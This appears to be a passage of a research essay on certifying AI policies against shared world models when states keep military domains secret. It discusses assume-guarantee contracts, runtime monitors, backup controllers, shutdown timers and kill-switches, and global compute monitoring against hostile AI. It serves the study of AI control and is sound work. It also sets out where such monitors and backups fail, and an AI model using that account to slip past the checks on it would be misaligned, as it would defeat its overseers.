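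Menghi and colleagues prove that checking a proposed filling against its constraint gives the same result as inserting it and checking the whole system. They wanted to avoid repeating work, but their proof is also useful for secrecy. Rival states could compute the constraint from the shared model and give it to the owner, who would check the hidden domain without showing it to anyone else. The other states would have to trust the owner's report of the outcome, unless the owner could prove it cryptographically without revealing the domain.

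Two owners may also have to share a constraint. In the message example, it is enough for either box to always succeed. If different states own the boxes, each may prefer that the other provide this guarantee, and the mathematics doesn't determine which of them should.

The method is for sequential systems, where control is either inside a box or outside it, whereas a naval base keeps working while the AI acts. Xie and Dang, in *Model-checking Driven Black-box Testing Algorithms for Systems with Unspecified Components*, use a model closer to this case, in which a visible system and an unknown component exchange signals as they run. They too derive a condition on the component that holds if and only if the whole system meets its requirement. For the grid, the derivation takes one line. If the AI is to export 80 MW, the site must keep to

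h ≤ 1,000 − 800 − 80 = 120 MW.

### Contracts and circular promises

An owner who accepts this condition has made a contract. The verifier can then certify that supply never falls short with exports of 80 MW, provided h never exceeds 120 MW.

An accurate description of the site allowed only 50 MW of exports, because the site's load does reach 150 MW. The contract allows another 30 MW because the site would have to run its own generators, draw on batteries or postpone some work at its busiest. A contract therefore changes how a secret domain operates as well as describing it, and the domain's owner may want to be paid for agreeing to it.

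The owner will probably want conditions too. For instance, the contract might promise 120 MW only while the voltage on the cable stays normal, because a dip would start the site's emergency equipment. The AI's certificate must then also prove that the voltage stays normal. Xie and Dang use the Ariane 5 rocket to show what can happen when a part moves to new conditions. Its developers reused software from Ariane 4 without testing it properly in the new system, because they assumed that the relevant parts of the two rockets were much the same. On its first flight, in June 1996, the rocket veered off course and exploded in less than a minute.

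*Assume-guarantee reasoning* is the general method for combining such promises. Each party proves that its part keeps a guarantee as long as certain assumptions hold, and the verifier checks that the guarantees together make all the assumptions true. Capucci and Myers credit the method to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026).

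The reasoning can easily become circular. Suppose the site promises to draw at most 120 MW if exports are at most 80, and the AI promises to export at most 80 MW if the site draws at most 120. If the site draws 150 MW while the AI exports 100, the grid is 50 MW short, but neither has broken its promise because neither promise applied.

Adding a delay makes the circle harmless. Let each promise refer to what the other side did a moment earlier. If both start within their limits, both are within them at the next moment, therefore at the moment after that, and so on for ever. Capucci and Myers build the delay into their definition of a system, in which the output depends on the present state and the input affects only the next one. A system keeps its contract if

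φ(s) and α(i) imply φ(s′), and φ(s) implies γ(o).

Here φ(s) means that the present state s is safe, α(i) means that the input i meets the assumption, γ(o) means that the output o meets the guarantee, and s′ is the next state. When several systems are connected, the verifier checks that their guarantees, together with the parties' assumptions about the outside world, imply each system's assumption. If this holds and every system starts in a safe state, the whole arrangement stays safe, even if the connections form a loop.

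Only the owner needs to know s and φ. The other parties can check the connections using α and γ alone, but they can't check that the hidden domain satisfies the first line of its contract.

### Disturbances that feed on each other

Fixed limits like 80 and 120 MW are convenient, but often the best that an owner can promise is that a bigger disturbance outside will cause at most a proportionally bigger one inside. Let x now be the size of a disturbance on the visible side of the grid, instead of exports, and let h be the disturbance inside the site. Each side reacts to the other, and the two contracts state

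x ≤ 10 + 0.5h

h ≤ 20 + 1.5x.

Substituting the second into the first gives

x ≤ 10 + 0.5(20 + 1.5x) = 20 + 0.75x.

So 0.25x ≤ 20, which means x is at most 80 and h is at most 20 + 1.5 × 80 = 140. Each trip around the loop reduces a disturbance to three quarters of its size, so it shrinks toward zero.

Now suppose that the site reacts a little more strongly, with 2 in place of 1.5. The same substitution gives

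x ≤ 10 + 0.5(20 + 2x) = 20 + x,

which is true of every x and so limits nothing. For example, x = 1,000 and h = 2,020 satisfy both contracts. If each side always reacts as strongly as its contract allows, x goes from 10 to 30 to 50 and keeps rising by 20 a round. This doesn't prove that the real grid is unstable, since neither side may ever react that strongly, but the verifier can't certify it.

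The bound gets much worse well before it disappears. If 1.9 replaces 1.5, x may reach 400 and h may reach 780. An owner who slightly understates how strongly a hidden domain reacts can therefore make a certificate badly wrong. The owner may also be reluctant to publish the figure. If the hidden domain were an air defence network and the disturbance were unusual traffic, a rival could learn from the figure how easily the network could be provoked.

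Real systems don't react in straight lines, and their disturbances change over time. Engineers usually handle this with a *Lyapunov function*, a number φ that measures how far a system is from rest. Capucci and Myers show how to combine such functions through contracts. Each owner proves an inequality of the form

rate of change of φ ≤ α(a) − κ(φ),

where a is the disturbance coming in, α limits how hard it can push the system away from rest, and κ is how hard the system pulls itself back. If the disturbance is small compared with φ, the right-hand side is negative and the system settles.

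Connecting systems uses up some of this pull. Capucci and Myers call the amount used the *slack*, and require the verifier to add it up and check that some pull remains. In the straight-line example, the loop uses 0.75 of a possible 1 and leaves 0.25. If the site's figure is 2, the loop uses all the pull.

Sound coarse-graining also works here, so an owner could do the proof on a rough private model. The two researchers, both funded by ARIA, give a proof rule that covers loops, but their worked stability example feeds one system's output into another with no return path. They leave practical software for later.

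### Why a rival should believe the promise

A conditional certificate is only as good as its condition. If the verifier proves that the risk of harm is at most ε when the owner keeps the promise, and the owner breaks it with probability q, then

P(harm) ≤ ε + q.

Pushing ε down to one in a million makes little sense if q might be one in ten. The other parties need some reason to think q is small.

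*Inspection* is the obvious method. Inspectors who may not look inside the box can still test it by varying its inputs and recording its outputs. According to Xie and Dang, testers who know the possible inputs and an upper limit on the number of internal states can reconstruct a component's complete internal structure this way. A thorough enough test would therefore reveal what the box was meant to hide. Xie and Dang's method reveals less because it runs only the tests that bear on the requirement. But a single test may still need on the order of n × m² steps, where n and m are the numbers of states in the visible system and the component. The testers must also be able to reset the component whenever they like, which is impossible with a real naval base.

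Testers don't need a limit on the number of states if they accept a weaker result. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2021) speeds up a procedure in which software learns an approximate model of a system from tests, checks that model against the specification, and then looks for differences between the model and the real system. Any violation the software confirms on the real system is genuine. If it finds no differences, it assumes the two are the same. This is a sensible way to look for bugs in a car's gearbox, the paper's test case, but an owner who knows when inspectors are coming could pass by complying only during their visit.

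*Penalties* may persuade the owner to keep a promise that nobody can check in advance. If the other parties would detect a breach one time in four, the fine must be more than four times what the breach is worth to the owner. That may work in an ordinary year, but a defence site is likely to need extra power in a crisis, when fines are unlikely to deter its owner. Penalties can lower q, but the verifier still won't know its value.

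A *physical limiter* at the interface is much better where one exists. The parties could install a circuit breaker on the cable, outside the fence, that disconnects the site if it draws more than 120 MW. They can all inspect it, and the shared model can include it like any other device. The limit on h then holds regardless of what the site's commander wants. For communications, engineers can use a data diode, a link whose hardware carries signals in only one direction.

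The breaker needs a moment to act, so the parties must set it somewhat below 120 MW. When it trips, demand suddenly falls by more than 100 MW, and the model must cover that disturbance too. A second, undeclared cable would bypass it. The owner also has to accept that outsiders' equipment may cut off a defence site when it is busiest. The owner would therefore probably want its own generators on site.

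*Runtime monitoring* cuts the AI's exports, rather than the site's load, when the load gets too high. Suppose a meter on the cable raises an alarm when the load passes 100 MW, and a simple backup controller then stops all exports within two seconds. If the site's load can't rise faster than 10 MW a second, it reaches at most 120 MW before the exports stop. So the AI can export 80 MW without any promise that the load will stay below 120 MW. Once exports stop, the grid can supply the site with up to 200 MW, which is more than the site ever draws.

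The parties still need to believe the figure of 10 MW a second. The type of equipment on the site may give them better grounds for trusting it than for trusting a promise about how much of that equipment the commander will switch on. They can protect some of the secret by sealing the meter so that it sends only the alarm. The neighbouring country will still notice when its imports stop, and can guess that the site is busy. It may also object to losing 80 MW at two seconds' notice, and if the safety specification covers its grid too, the verifier will have to account for that loss.

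A limiter or a monitor can thus replace much of the trust needed for promises about flows of power, water or data. Promises about decisions are harder to support. No breaker can stop a general from mistaking a grain train for an ammunition train. A monitor might notice that he had put his forces on alert, and the backup controller could stop the train, but by then his rivals may have put their forces on alert too.

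## AI policies that cannot be certified once a domain is hidden

A verifier cannot certify an AI policy whose safety depends on facts that a government keeps secret and makes no believable promise about. For example, whether a general mistakes a grain train for an ammunition train may depend on his orders, his alert level and what his radar showed an hour earlier. If his government hides these and offers no such promise, the verifier has to refuse to certify a policy of sending the train, even if the general would in fact have ignored it.

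### Two completions and one verdict

Let M be the shared model, and let A and B be two completions that both fit everything in it. Suppose that policy π is safe if A is the real world and unsafe if B is:

P_A(harm | π) ≤ ε < P_B(harm | π).

The verifier works from M, π and a certificate derived from M. These are the same whichever completion is real, so the verdict is the same too. If the verifier approves π, it approves an unsafe policy whenever B is real, so it isn't sound. Because B is possible, a sound verifier must refuse π, even if the real world is A and π is harmless.

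The formal basis comes from work on unfinished designs by Menghi, Rizzi and Bernasconi (2018). *Integrating Topological Proofs with Model Checking to Instrument Iterative Design* uses models in which each fact about a state is true, false or unknown. A requirement gets the verdict "unknown" if it holds for some ways of filling in the unknown values and fails for others. In one example, a cleaning robot is required to use suction only at the cleaning site. The designer hasn't decided whether it will also use suction on the way there, so the verdict is "unknown". Applying this to hidden domains is an inference, but a small one, because the definitions don't depend on why a value is missing.

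If part of a model is unspecified because the design is unfinished, the designer can fill it in by making a decision. The details of a hidden naval base are already fixed, but only its owner knows them. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models* (2017) treats an "unknown" verdict on merged states as a signal to refine the model, but the owner of a hidden domain has ruled out refinement.

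The parties could instead assign probabilities to the completions, say 99 per cent to A, and accept the average risk. That may be sensible, but the guarantee then depends on the 99 per cent figure, and rival states are unlikely to agree on one. A better option is a policy that takes a measurement before acting. If the AI reads a meter on the defence site's cable and exports only the power left over, the policy is safe whether the site is busy or idle, so the verifier can approve it. However, anyone who watches the exports can then estimate the meter reading.

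### Why a stronger prover does not help

Limited ability to prove theorems is unlikely to be the main obstacle to certifying these policies. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Two of the checking programs come with formal proofs that, given set theory, they cannot accept a false proof.

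Proving power can't make up for a missing guarantee about a hidden domain. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, independently checked the proof by compiling all 175,187 files and scanning them for anything that might bring in an unproved assumption. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The same scan could be run on a certificate for exporting 80 MW from the grid with the secret load. The prover can easily derive safety by assuming that the site never draws more than 120 MW. If nobody has promised that limit, the assumption will show up in the scan as an extra axiom, and a longer proof won't remove it.

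A proof from M alone would establish that the policy is safe in every completion, including B, where it is unsafe. If someone produced such a proof, either the prover would contain a mistake or the model would contain a contradiction. Similarly, geometers tried for some two thousand years to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms, until mathematicians showed that no proof was possible by describing geometries in which the other axioms hold but the postulate fails.

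Better provers do help when every completion gives the same answer but a method that uses little computation returns "unknown". For example, when a pump's state is unknown, the statement "the pump is on or the pump is off" is still true in every completion. The simpler of two methods that Menghi and colleagues describe marks each half as unknown, and therefore the whole statement as unknown. A stronger prover can resolve such cases, and a stronger planner can find policies that are safe in every completion. davidad wanted AI to play much the same role, supplying heuristics that affect how much computation the checker needs but not whether its results are correct. In the comments on davidad's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), the planner's inventor accepts that sound bounds may be too loose to justify confidence in a policy, in which case "the policy would not exit the box".

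A capable AI might also work out the secret from public traces such as ship movements and power flows. If the parties added its conclusions to the shared model, they could certify more policies, but the domain would no longer be hidden.

### Acting in a hidden domain or through it

Nobody has published a list of the AI policies that could not be certified using a joint world model with hidden domains. The classes in this section are inferences from the two-completions argument and the theory cited with each class. Cases without dates are illustrations.

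The clearest examples of policies that can't be certified are those that act inside the hidden domain. In grid dispatch, an AI decides every few minutes how much each power station generates. Suppose a state hides its transmission network and the AI plans to send 250 MW from north to south. The plan is safe if the line can carry 300 MW, but if it can carry only 200 MW, the line will overheat and disconnect. Certification assumes that the world model can predict the effects of the AI's own actions, which it can't do here because the line's capacity is hidden.

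For a single power line, the owner could publish its 200 MW limit and the AI could stay below it. In a real network, power spreads over all available routes, so one schedule changes the load on many lines. The verifier would need to know the lines' limits and how they connect, which is close to the map the owner wanted to hide.

This is awkward for the whole approach because grids are among its most promising uses. Dalrymple and colleagues single out protecting power, water and communications as a particularly significant application. The owner can still certify a dispatch policy privately against its own full model, so a state could run a safe AI on its grid without being able to show a rival that it is safe.

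Military logistics has the same problem. An AI that plans fuel deliveries might leave six tank wagons overnight at a depot, which is safe only if no ammunition is stored beside the siding. The army's planners know where the ammunition is and could check the plan themselves. But if the agreement is meant to reassure other countries about military AI, a private check would not do that.

Other policies act outside the hidden domain but have effects that pass through it and return. Suppose an AI reroutes civilian data around a broken cable, partly over fibre that a military network also uses. If the military lacks spare capacity, its operators may move their traffic onto civilian lines, including one that carries commands to water pumps. The verifier can't assume that military traffic will stay within its past range, because the AI has changed the conditions. Something similar happened in Texas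 in February 2021, when power cuts hit gas facilities that power stations depended on.

A limit on how strongly the hidden network reacts would let the verifier calculate the feedback. Without one, the verifier has to allow for any reaction. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) describes the same problem in automatic controller design. If the assumptions about the environment are too weak, the environment can behave in so many ways that no controller meets the specification. Similarly, the verifier may have to reject every way of handling the broken cable, including leaving it alone.

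### Warning systems and assets that nobody may name

Some actions are safe in one state of the hidden domain and dangerous in another. Suppose an AI schedules research rocket launches near a border. The chance that the neighbour's warning system misidentifies a rocket as a missile is one in a million on a calm day and one in a hundred on a day of high alert. The parties tolerate a risk of one in 100,000. Since calm and alert look identical in the shared model, the verifier must assume one in a hundred and refuse every launch, even if the neighbour is on alert only one day a year. The average risk over that year would still exceed the limit, at about one in 35,000, nearly all of it from the day of high alert.

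This case breaks the premise that situations which look the same in the shared model have the same consequences. The neighbour could fix this by answering a clearance request before each launch. It has good reason to answer honestly, because it also wants to avoid mistaking a research rocket for a missile. But if it refuses only when on alert, each refusal reveals an alert. It could hide alerts by also refusing on a random fifth of calm days. Only about one refusal in 74 would then mean a real alert, but a fifth of the launches would be lost.

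A different problem arises when the thing to protect is itself secret. Say a state has a listening station on the seabed and wants a guarantee that an AI's dredgers will not hit it. If the world model omits the station, the specification has no term for it, so the verifier can't check whether the dredgers will avoid it.

The station's owner could check each dredging plan privately against its own map and veto the dangerous ones. The owner knows everything in the shared model plus the station's position, so this check is better than the joint one for its own asset. But vetoes leak information about that position. If the station lies in one of 1,024 squares of sea, a rival can find it with ten proposals by proposing to dredge half the squares, seeing whether the owner vetoes the plan, and halving the remaining squares each time.

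Private checks also miss harm that depends on two secrets at once, because nobody has a model of both domains, even if each owner models its own correctly. Suppose another state has hidden a sonar beacon nearby, which sounds when a large ship passes. The beacon's owner clears the dredger because the noise harms no ship. The station's owner clears the dredger because it keeps well away from the station. When the dredger passes the beacon, the beacon sounds and ruins the station's microphones.

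### Keeping a way back

People will accept more risk from an AI if they can stop it, restart what it has shut down, or undo its changes. Kolly and Segerie describe a *revert* step, in which people delete the top-level policy and repeat the earlier stages of modelling and training. The command to do this might travel over a network that a defence ministry has sealed. In one completion the command always gets through, but in another the ministry blocks outside traffic during a crisis. A coarse model may therefore show a route that is missing when people need it, as with the hospital's spare line.

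*A list of core AI safety problems* proposes a shutdown timer in place of a shutdown button, so that the AI stops at a set time and people can then change course. Dalrymple and colleagues include both remote kill-switches and hardware with a built-in time limit among the things that engineers could verify fairly soon. Where the communications network is secret, the time limit is much safer because it works without a message having to arrive.

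A shutdown timer requires that stopping is safe, which isn't true of a controller halfway through opening a dam's gates in a flood. The timer's length matters too. Kolly and Segerie suggest something like a week for the top-level policy, so people who notice a fault on Monday might have to wait until Sunday for it to run out.

Restarting is harder to guarantee than stopping. After a blackout, many power stations need outside electricity before they can generate any. If the only generator that can start unaided belongs to a military base, the verifier can guarantee a restart only if the base has committed to making its generator available. Rollback is also hard to guarantee. A water company can restore yesterday's records, but that doesn't undo anything a hidden military system has already done in response to today's false readings. Both cases violate the assumption that people can return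 to an earlier state whenever they want to.

### Rules against revealing the domain

A state may let an AI work near its base on condition that the AI's behaviour doesn't reveal what the base is doing. Suppose the AI delivers food to the neighbouring town and sends six lorries on Tuesday. The record of that Tuesday can't show whether a secret has leaked. If the AI would have sent six lorries whatever the base was doing, an observer learns nothing from the number. If it sends six when the base is on alert and four otherwise, anyone who counts the lorries can tell when there is an alert.

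Computer scientists call a property that compares several runs a *hyperproperty*. As Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, explains, nobody can judge information flow from individual runs. The classic rule is *noninterference*, under which an observer without clearance must see exactly what they would have seen if the secret party had done nothing. In the simplest version, for any two runs r and r′ that differ only in what the base does,

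visible(r) = visible(r′).

Dalrymple and colleagues allow hyperproperties in a safety specification, so the parties could write such a rule down. According to Finkbeiner, specification languages can also express weaker rules that permit the release of chosen facts or limit how much information escapes.

A sound coarse model is enough to prove that the town never floods, but not to prove that an alert at the base stays secret. Suppose the shared model allows either four or six lorries on any day, whether or not the base is on alert. Every real day fits this model. According to the model, an observer who counts six lorries learns nothing about the alert, because six can occur in either case, but in reality six lorries might always mean an alert. The extra runs that make the model an over-approximation also make the secret look better protected than it is.

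*Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) gives a software example of this. Several processes share a stack, a store from which a program removes the most recently added item first. If each stack operation happens in one indivisible step, nobody who controls the order in which the processes run can make the public variables reveal a secret one. Replacing this ideal stack with a practical one that refines it preserves the program's safety properties but makes the leak possible. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) discusses the general effect, called the "refinement paradox", in which adding detail usually preserves safety properties but not security ones.

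The verifier can still approve an AI that bases its choices only on information the observers already have. If the number of lorries depends only on published population figures, an observer could have calculated it in advance and learns nothing from counting them. Under this rule, the AI cannot use orders from the base's kitchen to set the number. The rule doesn't cover actions that provoke a visible response. If the AI closes a road and patrols appear within minutes, observers learn something about the base, and predicting that response would have required a model of the base.

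### Defence against hostile AI

davidad originally wanted a safe AI that would help end the period of acute risk, and in the comments described it as "anti-AGI", a defence against other people's artificial general intelligence. *A list of core AI safety problems* includes the danger that someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first, possibly after stealing it. The paper proposes to address this with a nearly global limit on computing power and the monitoring needed to enforce it.

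A hidden data centre defeats such a guarantee. In one completion, a defence ministry uses it to store satellite images, and in another, to train an AI far above the limit. An AI that monitors every visible data centre and reports that all is well could be right or disastrously wrong, because the verifier has no grounds to assume that its list of possible sources of danger is complete. Physical limits may narrow the possibilities. For example, a site with a 20 MW cable and no generators of its own can't run a 200 MW data centre, but inspectors would need to know whether it has generators.

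A cyberattacker chooses the worst case on purpose. Hostile software that controls machines in a hidden network can look for any route the defenders left out of their model. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) gives a way to find what the defenders would need to rule out. Given a specification that no system can meet, its algorithm first finds a minimal set of environment moves to forbid. It then adds fairness conditions, which might require that a request sent repeatedly eventually gets an answer.

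For a hidden network, the result would be a list of promises to ask of its owner. The owner might make them in good faith and then lose control of the machines to an intruder. Hardware at the boundary, such as a one-way data link, can enforce some of the prohibitions regardless of who is in control, but it can't make a compromised network answer a request.

This problem affects the hardening of one's own systems much less. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide, and the top rank uses no world model, only a specification that holds in every possible world. For example, a pump controller might come with a proof that no message without the right key can change its settings. The proof covers messages from a hidden network too, as long as the key stays secret and the hardware works as described. Ammann argues that verifying software on a large scale could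 end the cycle of attacks and new defenses, and most of that work can be done without a model of a rival's domain.

A policy of striking back against cyberattacks cannot be certified with a world model that hides military systems, because an AI that disables the computers behind an attack has to know what else they do. If one of them also serves an early-warning radar, shutting it down could start the war that the policy was meant to prevent.

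### Long plans

A guarantee about a hidden domain also holds only for a limited time. The missile battery has a range of 300 kilometres and is stationed 500 kilometres from the port where an AI schedules cranes. If the battery can travel at 40 kilometres an hour and nobody outside can see it, it could be within range after five hours. The verifier can certify the cranes for those five hours, and then somebody has to confirm the battery's position. This check is needed because the area where the battery might be has grown, even though the cranes' plan is no riskier in itself.

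Errors in the model also accumulate. If the chance of a model error at each step is δ, Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound of (1 − δ)^n for n steps. When δ is 0.001, the bound is about 0.90 after 100 steps, 0.37 after 1,000, and about one in 22,000 after 10,000. An AI that adjusts a grid every five minutes takes 100 steps in a little over eight hours and 1,000 in three and a half days. Keeping the bound at 0.90 for a whole year would require a δ of about one in a million.

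These figures are lower bounds rather than forecasts, since many model errors do no harm. But δ has to hold at every step, whatever happened before it, so an estimate from quiet months is weak evidence about a domain whose owner may run it quite differently in a crisis.

### What the verifier can still approve

The verifier can approve a policy that is safe in every completion. A policy is most likely to meet this condition if its task is local, short, reversible or physically insulated from the hidden domain. Translating a program from one computer language to another is a very local task. Dalrymple and colleagues use it as an example, with a specification that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain kinds of security flaw. Another of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Neither example depends much on military facts such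 as the location of a rival's submarines.

Insulation depends on how a facility is built. If a waterworks has its own generator, a week's fuel and control cables that connect to nothing else, the verifier can allow for any behavior of the public grid for a week. For a task to be reversible, people must be able to undo its effects as well as the action itself. An AI can cut electricity exports in two seconds, and the grid recovers. It can also call back a train, but a general who has already seen the train will remember it.

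Kolly and Segerie describe an AI that delegates to narrow agents, each of which might run for a minute in a defined area and at one level of detail. These limits suit hidden domains well, although Kolly and Segerie proposed them for other reasons. The top-level policy that writes the agents' instructions is harder to certify, because its effects have a week to reach a hidden domain and return.

A commenter on their explanation doubted that anyone could prove a robot factory safe by these methods, and thought a factory was about the minimum for AI to be useful. Secrecy isn't the main obstacle in that case, because the robots and workers are visible and hidden domains affect the factory mostly through its power supply and deliveries. If the factory can stop safely when either fails, the verifier doesn't need to model where the power and deliveries come from. It still has to model the robots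 and workers, and the commenter expected the method to fail at that step.

### Short plans with a backup controller

Short plans may be less restrictive than they seem. Ammann points out that an advanced AI can run for a long time under a series of short guarantees, if each one ensures that the backup controller can still take over. Ammann cites the design in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021). CPS are cyber-physical systems, such as robots and aircraft.

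At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command. A second controller adds further commands that should lead to a safe condition, such as a car stopped at the roadside. A decision module then checks that the whole sequence is safe, even if the last command repeats forever. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the sequence it stored earlier. The module therefore always has a checked sequence to use, so the system stays safe even if both controllers are faulty. In one simulation, F-16 aircraft collided when neural networks controlled them directly. With the decision module, fifteen aircraft crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

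This recovers much of what is lost to secrecy. The grid that exports 80 MW works on the same principle, with a meter on the site's cable and an automatic cut-off. It can run for years, although nobody could predict the site's load that far ahead.

The proof has a condition, however. Mehmood and colleagues describe the system by

x′ = f(x, u, w),

where x is the present state, u the command, w a disturbance from outside and x′ the next state. The stored sequence must be safe for every disturbance in an agreed set W. A hidden domain can affect every part of this except the command. On the grid, the meter helps to establish x, the limit of 10 MW a second on changes in the site's load restricts how fast the state can change, and W has to include every load the site might reach. Cutting exports works because the grid can then supply the site with 200 MW. If the site could draw 250 MW, the grid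 would fall short even without exports, and the module would have no safe sequence to store.

Checking a sequence at run time requires an accurate model of the system. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider this overly burdensome, since conventional control theory requires one too. That is reasonable for aircraft, whose makers can measure how they fly. Outsiders can't measure a hidden domain that way, and if they make W very wide to be safe, the module may reject everything the AI proposes and still count as correct by the paper's definition.

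Short plans do not improve the horizon bound by themselves. Ten certificates of 100 steps, at about 0.90 each, still multiply to about 0.37. The bound improves when monitors detect that the model has gone wrong and the system switches to the backup in time. If the monitors and backup together deal with 99 per cent of errors, the effective δ falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the bound after 1,000 steps rises to 0.99. If half of the errors begin in a hidden domain where the monitors miss them, the bound is only 0.61, even if the backup deals with all the others. Better monitoring of the visible world therefore eventually stops helping. This calculation is an inference from the published formula.

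The backup should therefore depend on the hidden domain as little as possible. In Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving car example, the backup has a smaller safety specification and weaker assumptions about its surroundings than the main system. On the grid, the main policy might assume the site stays below 120 MW, while the backup allows for 200 MW. The signal to cut exports should run over its own wire, not through a military exchange. If a hospital's emergency supply comes through a naval base, it should count as a backup only once the base has committed to a supply it can maintain in a crisis.

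Some harm happens too fast for any backup to prevent. Once a warning system has mistaken a research rocket for a missile, blowing up the rocket may not reassure anyone. A backup can't retract a leaked secret either, and switching to the backup may itself reveal one, as with the neighbour's interrupted imports. An attacker inside the hidden domain could also trigger the switch deliberately, raising the site's load to cut off the neighbour's power.

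The obvious backup for the grain train is to stop. The verifier can prove that the brakes work and the track ahead is clear, but not that stopping just short of the border would calm a general who has watched the train approach at night.

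## Experiments with agents that plan on partial models

If agents can plan well without a full model, a verifier that refuses every plan touching a hidden domain will reject many good plans. Researchers have tested whether agents can do this by training them on models that summarise or omit most of the world. They wanted to save computing time, because simulating a whole city is slow. The agents mostly did well, but the researchers measured average performance, whereas a certificate has to hold for the particular plan the AI picks.

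### An exact summary of the outside world

A waiter who works with a cook needs to know how long a dish will take, but not how the cook makes it. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019) use this example in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* to introduce *influence-based abstraction*, a way of working out what an agent must know about the rest of the world to plan as well as if it knew everything.

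The modeller first separates the local part of the world, which the agent will model in full, from the rest. The next step is to find the *influence sources*, the outside variables that act directly on the local part. On the grid with the secret load, the only influence source is the load itself, since whatever else happens at the defence site affects the grid only through the cable. The modeller then finds the parts of the visible history, D, that help to predict the influence source, and computes I(u | D), the probability that the source has the value u after that history. The agent can now predict its own part of the world with

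P(s′ | s, a, D) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, u) · I(u | D),

where s is the present local state, a the agent's action, s′ the next local state, and the sum runs over all values of u.

Suppose the site's engineers tend to charge their batteries after an hour of heavy exports. The site's load has a 30 per cent chance of reaching 150 MW after such an hour and a 5 per cent chance after any other. Otherwise it stays below 100 MW. An AI planning to export 80 MW at peak demand can work out its risk of causing a shortage from these two probabilities and the last hour's exports, without knowing that the batteries exist.

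Oliehoek and colleagues prove that, with this summary, the best policy for the small model does as well in the full world as the best policy for the full model. Two of their conditions matter for secrecy. First, every variable that directly affects the agent's rewards or observations must be in the local part, so the modeller can't summarise away something that the safety specification is supposed to protect. Second, everyone else must follow a fixed policy, though that policy can be a rule for learning or reacting. A general who responds to passing trains in a settled way would qualify, but if his government changes his orders, the summary is out of date. An owner who published such a summary would in effect be making a contract about probabilities, and would also reveal to rivals that the site reacts to exports.

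Computing the summary is usually intractable. The number of possible histories doubles with every yes-or-no observation and passes a billion after thirty, and each history may need a hard calculation. Oliehoek and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, though some cases are easy. In one of their examples, a satellite may send a route plan to a Mars rover. The plan stays available once it arrives, so the rover only has to remember when it arrived and can ignore the satellite's battery and other duties. But someone with the full model must still do the calculation, and for a hidden domain only the owner can do it.

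### The cost of an approximate summary

In practice, researchers train a neural network to approximate the summary. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, prove a limit on what the approximation can cost:

V* − V ≤ 2h² · |R| · (largest error in I).

V* is the expected total reward of the best policy, V is that of the policy planned with the approximate summary, h is the number of steps, and |R| is the largest reward or penalty in any one step. The error for a given history is the sum of the absolute errors in all the predicted probabilities. If the true probability of a high load is 0.55 and the network predicts 0.50, the error is 0.1, because the predicted probability of a low load is also off by 0.05. The bound uses the largest error over all histories.

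The bound is sound but loose. In one test problem, a rover takes six steps, earns 10 points for reaching its target and loses half a point for each failed move. The bound multiplies the error by 2 × 36 × 10 = 720, so an error of 0.1 gives a bound of 72 points, although the best and worst possible totals are only about 13 points apart. The bound guarantees a loss of less than one point only if the error stays below 0.0014 for every history.

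Safety requires much smaller errors. If the only penalty is one point for a disaster, the expected penalty equals the probability of disaster. Over 100 steps, the factor is 20,000, so keeping the added risk below one in 10,000 would require that the network's error never exceed five in a billion.

Congeduti and colleagues trained networks on three small problems. In the first, a network learned from 10,000 samples to predict whether a satellite would help the rover, and from about the sixth round of training the resulting policy was close to the best possible. In the second, an agent controlled one of four traffic lights and had to predict cars arriving from two directions. In the third, one of two firefighters had to guess what the other was doing at a house out of sight. In all three, the policies improved as the prediction errors fell.

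These were average errors, but the bound requires the maximum error. Congeduti and colleagues expect a low average to go with a low maximum in many problems, but acknowledge that finding the maximum is intractable for large problems. They also prove a version of the bound that uses errors measured on data, but it requires enough samples of every possible history, which for a military domain would include the opening hours of a war.

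### Traffic lights and warehouse robots

Larger experiments use *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Suau, He and colleagues (2022), in *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators*, trained an agent to run the lights at one junction in a simulated grid of 25. Conventional controllers ran the other 24. The full simulator followed every car in the network. The local simulator, which needed less computation, followed only the cars near one junction, while a neural network predicted whether a car would arrive on each of the junction's four incoming lanes. In a second task, 36 warehouse robots fetched items from shelves, and neighbouring robots shared some of the shelves. One robot had to learn, while a network predicted where its four neighbours would be.

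After two million training steps, the agents trained on the small simulators performed as well in the full simulator as agents trained in it, and their training took about a third of the time. This is encouraging for black-boxing, because four yes-or-no signals at each step were enough to represent the rest of a small city.

The predictor didn't have to be very good. When the researchers replaced it with a fixed 10 per cent chance of a car on each lane, the traffic agent did as well at one junction and nearly as well at another. With a fixed chance of 50 per cent, it did worse. In the warehouse, the robot learned the basic job with a fixed average but performed somewhat worse than with the predictor. The other robots went for the oldest items first, so an old item was likely to disappear before the learning robot got there, and the average didn't capture this.

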